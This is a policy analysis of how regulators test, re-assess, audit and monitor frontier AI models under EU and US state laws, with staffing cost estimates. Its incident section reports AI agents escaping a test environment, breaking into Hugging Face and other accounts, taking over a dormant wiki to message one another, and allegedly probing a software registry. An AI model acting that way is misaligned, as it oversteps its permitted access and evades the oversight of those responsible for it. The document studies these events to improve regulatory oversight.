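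The order itself is less clear about this. It gives the NSA director the decision on the threshold, after consulting other officials, but it lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies, without saying who answers. The several agencies involved in the reviews might check one another to some extent. But they would all use the same classified benchmarks, so the objection still holds for errors in the tests.

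The Federation proposes that federally funded research and development centres act as outside assessors of models, but federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres are independent organisations that do long-term research for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

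This would let the assessors see classified tests and give them no reason to please developers. It would protect them less from government pressure, because the Defense Department sponsors the centres the Federation has in mind, and the NSA is part of that department. An assessor that depends on one customer for most of its work may hesitate to say that the customer's benchmarks are bad. Publishing even a short summary of each disagreement between the assessors and the NSA would make such hesitation easier to spot.

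The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Its separate proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, calls for a new centre of the same type at the Commerce Department. The centre could provide technical help that CAISI would struggle to hire on its $10 million budget.

### What a year of testing might cost

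When Obernolte withdrew the $100 million proposal, the reason was that nobody yet knew how much CAISSI needed. A rough estimate is possible:

staff needed = models × risk areas × assessments a year × staff time for each assessment

This estimate is an illustration, and most of its inputs are assumptions. Suppose a government assesses ten models every quarter for three risks: hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, which are the examples NIST gives of CAISI's priorities. That makes 120 assessments a year, counting each risk separately.

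Every assessment starts with a light round, and some go on to a deep one. The light round takes an assumed three people two weeks, the upper end of AISI's range for an automated round with checking and reporting. The deep round takes 12 people, the most Stein and colleagues thought a single threat would require, for an assumed six weeks. Each person works 45 weeks a year and costs $300,000, including overheads.

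| Assessments that go on to the deep round | Full-time staff | Staff cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | $5 million |
| One in ten | 35 | $11 million |
| One in four | 64 | $19 million |
| All | 208 | $62 million |

If one assessment in ten needed a closer look, the work would use slightly more than CAISSI's whole budget, which also has to fund its work on standards and guidance. It would also occupy almost everyone in the EU's 36-person unit, if all of them were testers. The $20 million a year in the House bill would just cover the third row. These matches are partly luck, since different assumptions about pay or team size would change every row. The gap between the rows is more informative because it shows that the money and staff a regulator needs depend mostly on how often a light test leads to a deep one. AISI has said it doesn't yet know how reliably its light tests pick out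 the right cases.

The inputs multiply, so small changes add up quickly. Following 20 models for six risks would quadruple the number of assessments. Replacing quarterly rounds with yearly ones would cut the staff needed by three-quarters, but the regulator would rely on outdated results for much longer.

Computing adds less to the cost than staff do, at least for now. Suppose each attempt at a simulated cyber attack uses 100 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's published comparison, and tokens cost $5 per million. One attempt would cost $500, and 20 would cost $10,000. At $10,000 each, all 120 assessments would cost $1.2 million a year. But AISI found no sign that results had stopped improving at 100 million tokens. Using ten times as many tokens would cost $12 million a year, more than the staff in the second row.

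Trials that compare volunteers with and without a model's help could also be expensive. Paying 100 participants $50 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $200,000. One such trial a year for each of the ten models would add $2 million annually, not counting the cost of laboratories or researchers.

The estimate omits several other large items. Testers have to replace benchmarks that become too easy for models, negotiate access, maintain secure facilities and follow up incidents. A regulator also needs people to inspect company records and lawyers to enforce its demands if a developer resists. Neither the estimate nor these additional items cover the products that other companies build on foundation models.

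The time between a release and a published result is easier to document. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI dated its assessment July 8, and NIST (2026) released it on July 17, a month after the model came out. The earlier worked example assumed the same delay. This delay may be shorter than usual, because Z.ai had published the weights and CAISI did not need the company's permission to run them.

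Regulators in other industries have far more people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget request for fiscal 2025 covered roughly 2,900 full-time staff, when the country had 94 working power reactors. That is about 31 people per reactor, while the second row of the table shows between three and four per model. The Commission's figure somewhat overstates its staffing per reactor, since it also regulates nuclear fuel, waste and the medical use of radioactive materials. But reactors don't get new versions every few months, as foundation models can.

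Third-party evaluators could take on some of this work, but probably not the most demanding part. If private evaluators did all the light rounds in the second row, which mostly need ordinary access to a model, the government would need 16 fewer staff. It would still need 19 people for the deep assessments, where classified information and access to a model's internal workings matter most, and a few more to check the evaluators. The light rounds would also need funding. If developers paid for them through a pooled fund, a regulator on CAISSI's budget could spend most of its money on the models that look dangerous.

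## Legal texts: powers to inspect and duties to re-assess

The EU AI Office can compel developers to give it access that British and American testers have to negotiate. American states have mostly required developers to write down their safety practices, follow them and publish test results, although Illinois will add compulsory audits in 2028. Outside testing of models from training through deployment is still only proposed in the United States.

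### What the EU can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can request the documents the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

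Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission can use this power to check compliance if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The article's wording doesn't limit the regulator to one evaluation per model. A regulator that wants to retest a model after an update would do better to investigate a particular risk, such as help with hacking, because it then doesn't have to show that its existing information is insufficient.

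Under Article 92, the European Commission can ask for access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the connection that customers' software uses to reach a model. The article doesn't mention weights or log probabilities, which would help detect silent updates, but "further appropriate technical means" could plausibly cover both. Article 92(7) allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

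The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel. Under the panel's founding rules on EUR-Lex, members must be independent of every AI provider, and the Commission should pay them adequately. This removes the problem of developers choosing and paying their own examiners, at least for evaluations the Commission orders.

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", but a bad result doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. Under *Article 93*, a developer can offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them binding. A commitment to repeat certain tests every quarter would suit a model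 near a dangerous threshold.

Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate systemic-risk models. On a literal reading, the Commission could fine a developer for skipping a re-assessment but could not order it to carry one out, unless the Commission's own evaluation had already raised a serious concern.

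Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, including for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

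### The first requests

The AI Office began with Article 91. On August 24, 2026, it asked developers about security, including how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

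These are sensible opening questions for a regulator with few testers. The AI Office could use the answers to identify which developers already have credible outside evaluation, and concentrate on the others. But the answers are developers' descriptions of their own practices. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that not every provider received a request, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Outsiders don't know what those companies disclosed in private.

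If a developer doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request under threat of a fine. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which fits this approach. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on a model to report problems. Those companies may notice an unannounced update before regulators do.

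The Act applies less clearly to models that nobody outside the developer can use. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, although Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. The legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this exclusion leaves a loophole, since the OpenAI models that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still in internal testing.

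The Commission's July 2025 guidelines narrow the loophole by treating a model's life as beginning with its main training run. A developer that plans to sell a model therefore has to assess it during development. It is less clear what applies to a model that a developer keeps for its own research, which may be its most capable.

### When a developer must test again

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it sets no timetable. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements in another way. Mätzler takes the August requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have either signed or found another way to comply.

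Signatories write a Model Report for each systemic-risk model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code gives these examples:

- The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
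- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better evaluation methods, or new evidence against the old ones, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment and update the report before customers get the changed model. This resembles the advance notice in the earlier worked example. The last item on the list also covers techniques that users discover.

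Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. On the earlier assumption of one material change every three months, a result that testers renewed only twice a year would be outdated 57% of the time, even if it arrived immediately. Keeping assessments current therefore has to depend mainly on the duty to assess deliberate changes, with the timetable as a backstop.

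That duty depends on the word "materially", and the developer is the first to judge what it means. A developer that considers a change minor doesn't have to report it to the AI Office, so the Office may never learn of a judgment it could have questioned. The Code partly addresses this by asking for lighter tests at set points, which a developer can define by elapsed time, computing power or the tools a model has. These tests may still miss cases that need a closer look.

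### When an outsider must take part

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own teams, test a systemic-risk model. It allows two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer", which roughly means that it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks than a model that has already passed and has no other known feature that adds risk. The other applies if the developer searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, but couldn't find anyone qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

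The exception for failed searches is understandable, because a law can't create evaluators quickly. But few organisations can test the most advanced models thoroughly, so the exception could remove the requirement for the models where it matters most. A regulator could ask for evidence of the search, including whom the developer approached and what access and pay it offered.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the rules on disclosing flaws. This is a limited form of the safe harbour that Abraham and Bucknall proposed. It is much better for evaluators than terms of service that forbid benchmarking, although the developer still decides which applicants to accept.

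### A prompt, a fine-tune and a bigger budget

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code sells a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, then rewrites its system prompt, fine-tunes it on hacking exercises, or lets customers use ten times as much computing power per task. Whether the developer has to re-assess the model depends more on the effect of the change than on the kind of change.

A new system prompt that makes the model more polite would not trigger a full assessment, but one that makes it markedly more willing to help with attacks should, because the Code covers tendencies as well as capabilities. Fine-tuning on hacking exercises would probably trigger one, however little computing power it took. The larger budget probably would too, if it made the model materially more capable. The developer could hardly assume that it made no difference, because models did better in the AI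 Security Institute's simulated attacks after a tenfold increase in budget.

The position changes if a customer fine-tunes the model. The Commission's guidelines treat anyone who modifies a model as a provider, with duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. In this example, the threshold is 10^26 operations. Going by Davidson and colleagues' findings, fine-tuning would typically take less than 3 × 10^24. A customer could therefore make the model much better at hacking while staying far below the threshold. The original developer would have to react if it found out, but it may not be able to see what customers do with a model whose weights it has published.

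California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses a different test. A developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Change | Developer under the EU Code | Customer under the EU guidelines | Developer under SB 53 |
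|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | If the effect is material | No | Probably not |
| Small fine-tune | If the effect is material | No | Perhaps |
| Ten times the computing budget per task | If the effect is material | No | Probably not |
| Users discover a better technique | If it undermines the earlier assessment | No | No |

The Code's test measures the right thing for this purpose and the customer threshold does not, though the threshold is easy to apply because it is a number. The Code's test is as hard to apply as Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger, but regulators could make it more predictable by publishing examples of material and immaterial changes.

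### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. In their transparency reports, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

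That last duty applies to models that are not on sale, which the EU Act may not cover. Huxiu also notes that SB 53 counts the computing power used for retraining. Small updates therefore add up over time, which they don't under the EU's test for customers. But the total determines only whether a developer is covered, and an increase doesn't trigger a new assessment.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same revenue threshold. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Both states require developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results (Anthropic, *Policy on the AI Exponential*), but neither requires them to hire an outside evaluator.

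Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Huxiu reports that the law explicitly covers the development of models as well as their release.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
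| Main documents | Safety framework, test summaries, internal-use summaries | Safety framework, test summaries | Independent audit reports from 2028 |
| Outside assessor | Developer must disclose any role | Optional | Compulsory, every year |

A yearly audit is too infrequent to track capability, as the earlier worked example showed. It is better suited to checking whether a developer keeps its promises, such as running the tests its framework requires after each update. Company procedures change more slowly than models, so findings about procedures should stay accurate longer. An auditor reviewing a year of updates could also find changes that the developer wrongly treated as immaterial.

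None of these laws gives a state the AI Office's power to test a model or take it off the market. Under SB 53, a dangerous test result isn't in itself a violation, but the state's attorney general can sue a developer that hides the result, makes false statements about the risk or breaks its own framework. A developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it would owe no penalty. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that makes $50 billion a year, compared with the EU's 3%.

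### "Trust but verify"

SB 53's defenders say it leaves so much to developers on purpose. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, but that waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It relies on developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose how those practices work, and then on public bodies to check what developers say.

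The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom. It suits a field in which tests quickly become too easy. A law that named a benchmark in 2024 would now require developers to run a test that almost every new model passes, whereas a framework can change every few months.

But SB 53 does more to establish trust in developers than to verify what they report. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a California Assembly analysis. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without strong outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This is plausible, because an attorney general who sees only what a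 developer chose to write is unlikely to notice what it left out. The main exception is when a whistleblower, whom the law protects, reports the omission.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to strengthen its supply of evaluators, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also list choices the state still has to make, including how detailed a framework must be, which directly affects re-assessment. An auditor can check almost nothing if the framework requires retesting only "when appropriate", but an outsider could prove a breach if it required retesting after any new tool or any tenfold increase in budget.

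### California licenses the auditors first

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. The state must set up the registry by January 1, 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors can conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

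The two laws cover different jobs. A registered auditor checks whether a company meets its legal duties. The California Assembly describes verification organisations as "effectively super-auditors" that can assess whether a model goes beyond the minimum. AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

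California has therefore set rules for auditors before requiring leading developers to hire one. Illinois has done the reverse, and its first compulsory audits could begin a year before California's registry has to open. Setting standards first should make a later mandate safer, because unqualified firms won't already dominate the market. But evaluators have little reason to invest in staff and secure facilities until developers have to hire them. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up both laws.

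A researcher who tests a public model without checking anyone's legal compliance probably isn't conducting a covered audit. The state should make this clear in the detailed rules. Otherwise, a law meant to improve outside scrutiny could discourage the academics who monitor deployed services for a few dollars a year.

### What California and Amodei propose

On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations that would create the missing mandate. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to the Governor of California. Companies would need verified procedures for containing their models and shutting them down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which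 an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

Testing at every stage would catch problems that a test before release cannot. During training, evaluators could find a dangerous capability before the developer built products around it. After deployment, they could retest when the developer added a tool or users found a new technique. But the proposal would need far more staff than anything California does now. The earlier estimate of 35 people for ten models didn't include tests during training.

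Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for regulatory markets, was one of the four expert advisers. The recommendations keep the part of that proposal in which government sets the standards and independent bodies check that they are met. The recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

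Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and control over the industry's overall pace. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risk each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. This would settle the question the EU Act leaves open about unreleased models.

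Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, or even its internal training and use. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". All frontier companies would also have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices. These evaluators could see updates as the developer made them, rather than infer them from outside.

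The plan goes further than Anthropic's own framework of June 2026, which asked developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. It also waits 14 days after training a model before using that model for research that would improve later ones. Amodei wants a law partly because a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. The federal government currently has only the voluntary testing scheme under Executive Order 14409, and President Trump could veto a stricter one.

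### Objections from industry and its critics

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua. A developer could face an Illinois audit, a Californian one and an EU evaluation that ask for similar evidence in different forms. Duplication is a reasonable complaint, but it also supports the case for governments recognising one another's audits. State and foreign laws already have a good deal in common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments among the measures that recur in them.

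A single federal law would reduce duplication more, but only if it overrode state laws. Amodei opposes that for most safety rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. The worry about Connecticut's pilot scheme was that companies could use an audit as a legal shield, and an audit would be less useful for that if they remained liable.

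Cost is a weak objection for the companies that current laws target. The earlier estimate of $11 million a year for ten models is $1.1 million per model, or about 0.2% of revenue for a developer just reaching the $500 million threshold. Smaller companies have a better case. Lawfare, an American legal publication, reports that startups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them. One possible reason is that large customers pass their own obligations on to suppliers. California's recommended standards for all AI companies would add to this burden unless the state scaled them to the risk.

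Developers also have secrets to protect. Model weights are valuable to thieves, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents for such reasons if they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the originals for five years. But the more a company redacts, the less the public can check, and the more the public needs someone who can read the originals. The EU Code requires external evaluators to agree to protect confidential information, and Amodei proposes sharing sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators. Each additional person with access is a security risk, which favours using a few well-vetted evaluators over many.

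People with opposing views on regulation have made the accusation of regulatory capture, which is that expensive rules keep out new competitors and protect the companies that helped write them. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei first called for slowing it down.

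Amodei replies that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one company that broke its commitments could put the public at risk. The plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, a power that a company seeking only protection from rivals would be unlikely to request. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a rule that restrains the leading companies can still hurt newcomers more. Revenue thresholds and having a public body choose the evaluators both help with this.

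People can also unintentionally carry a company's assumptions into government. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the Californian office that receives developers' risk summaries. The report discloses these moves, and they don't show that its advice is wrong. Waiting periods before someone can inspect a former employer, and publishing who paid for each assessment, would be more practical than a ban on hiring anyone with industry ties. The field has so few experts that such a ban would leave regulators short of staff.

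## Incident reports and usage data: surveillance after release

A duty to re-assess a model after a material change is useful only if somebody notices the change. Incident reports and usage data can help people notice it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let a limited group of staff use a model built for long tasks. These staff saw kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes searching for such failures among ordinary customers by having a reasoning model examine how users respond to the answers they get.

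Usage data can also show how many people a problem might affect, which tests of a model's answers cannot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week.

### Linking use, incidents and harm

Governments could collect three kinds of information after release, according to Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. Different companies hold different parts of it:

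| Information | Who usually has it | What a government could request | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where customers use a model | Companies that host models | Number of users, and volume of use by sector and region | Competitors could learn where the market has gaps |
| What people do with an application | Application developers | Purposes, how often the application uses tools, and chat logs from users who consent | Privacy and trade secrets |
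| Incidents and effects | Often people outside the companies | Incident reports, refused requests and closed accounts | Incidents are hard to define, and companies may look less hard for misuse |

The paper calls the monitoring "interconnected" because it would link these sources to one another and to specific remedies. Suppose a regulator receives 30 reports of serious errors from hospitals and 30 from software companies. If usage data show that the hospitals made one million requests and the software companies 100 million, the reported error rate is 100 times higher in hospitals. If most of the hospital reports also involve one application that can search the web, the regulator knows which company to contact. If those reports began the week after an update, testers know which snapshots to compare.

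The remedy for an incident depends on its cause. If a tool is faulty, the application developer could remove it and the model could stay in use, whereas a new jailbreak calls for better safeguards. Stein and colleagues point to hospitals, where incident reporting works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. For foundation models, a regulator could decide in advance that, for example, a doubling of the incident rate would trigger a light round of tests.

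Regulators could start without new laws by following public reports of harm, asking companies to volunteer figures, and using the answers to decide what to ask next. But companies that volunteer may differ from those that don't, and compulsory surveys would include both. Britain's statistics office can already require businesses to answer surveys.

The case for linking these data is strong in principle, but it rests largely on evidence from other industries. Stein and colleagues leave the question of which methods work for AI to future research. Their comparisons with other industries are also mixed, since accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries. Linked data can also mislead about causes. If hospitals adopt a new model just as they cut staff, either change could explain a rise in errors.

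### What developers publish and withhold

Developers publish some usage data, usually as averages or examples. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages from consumer accounts by topic and purpose, but did not cover business accounts. A regulator can use it to learn how often people ask for help with writing, but not how a bank uses the same model to assess loans.

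OpenAI has also published reports on influence campaigns and state-backed hackers whose accounts it closed. These reports show how some people misuse models, but they can't show how much misuse the company missed. Without the total number of attempts, a regulator can't tell whether safeguards are improving. Stein and colleagues say companies have limited incentives to share more.

Companies mostly keep full conversation logs private, often for good reasons. But a regulator that sees only a company's summary depends on the company's choice of categories, dates and examples. Companies' answers to the AI Office's first questions about monitoring could show what other data exist, which the Office has to know before it can make more specific requests.

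### Who must report an incident

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
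| Who reports | Developers of systemic-risk models | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
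| Published results | No regular public figures | Yearly anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 | None yet |

The EU duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which also requires developers to track incidents and report possible remedies, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Under the Act, serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and certain violations of fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all. The Code of Practice allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It allows two days for disruption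 of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

California's definition is narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by tampering with a model's weights, stealing them or losing control of the model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to a dozen people would probably not qualify.

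A company that builds a product on a foundation model may see harm before the model's developer does. Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment. According to the European Commission, this duty was due to apply from August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the AI Office may depend on companies that build on foundation models to report harm voluntarily.

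### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The public learned of it in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw models in testing reach the open internet |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
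| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an AI agent whose owner it didn't know |
| July 21 | OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible |
| July 31 | European Commission officials said OpenAI had told them before the incident became public |
| August 26 | OpenAI published a technical report that described the earlier warnings |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the breach by July 16. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

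Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. But Commission officials told Reuters (Foo, 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before the companies' incidents became public. (Anthropic's models had entered three companies' systems during tests.) Both accounts could be true if the Commission knew and the Parliament didn't. The officials didn't say when they were informed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline.

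The complaint therefore seems wrong about the regulator, but Members of Parliament, other governments and companies with similar test environments could have benefited from an early warning. A regulator could send them a short notice within days and leave out details that would help attackers.

Faster reporting of the break-in would still have come weeks after the most useful warning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, quotes OpenAI's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The late-May escape happened about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff traced the June alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Reporting deadlines mostly depend on serious harm, which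 a near miss may not cause. If developers had been required to report even harmless escapes from test environments, the AI Office could have asked questions in June, although it could not yet enforce the rules.

EU reporting duties applied because GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe, according to DIGITAL SME, which represents smaller technology companies. But Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that future incidents may not be reportable. The obvious gap would be an escape that involved only an unreleased model. California's law can cover unreleased models, but an incident with no deaths or injuries and limited damage would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way.

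Less dramatic incidents have caused more confusion. In one case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and filled it with about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving an incident report about it. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The AI Office could settle such disputes by publishing a list of the reports it receives, with dates.

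Euractiv also confirmed with the Commission that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a third case, which independent researchers had revealed. The researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. The company also announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Perhaps neither case met the legal definition of a serious incident, but a regulator that relied only on formal reports would have missed some of these cases. Outsiders found two of them.

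In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that story in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The legal power to request more information matters because a first report is often incomplete. OpenAI was still adding to its account five weeks after it confirmed the incident.

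### Why report counts mislead

The number of incident reports depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

A regulator that knows only the number of reports can't tell which of the three has changed. In this invented example, reports double while the risk per use falls by 60%:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 250 million |
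| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 4 |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% |
| Reports | 50 | 100 |

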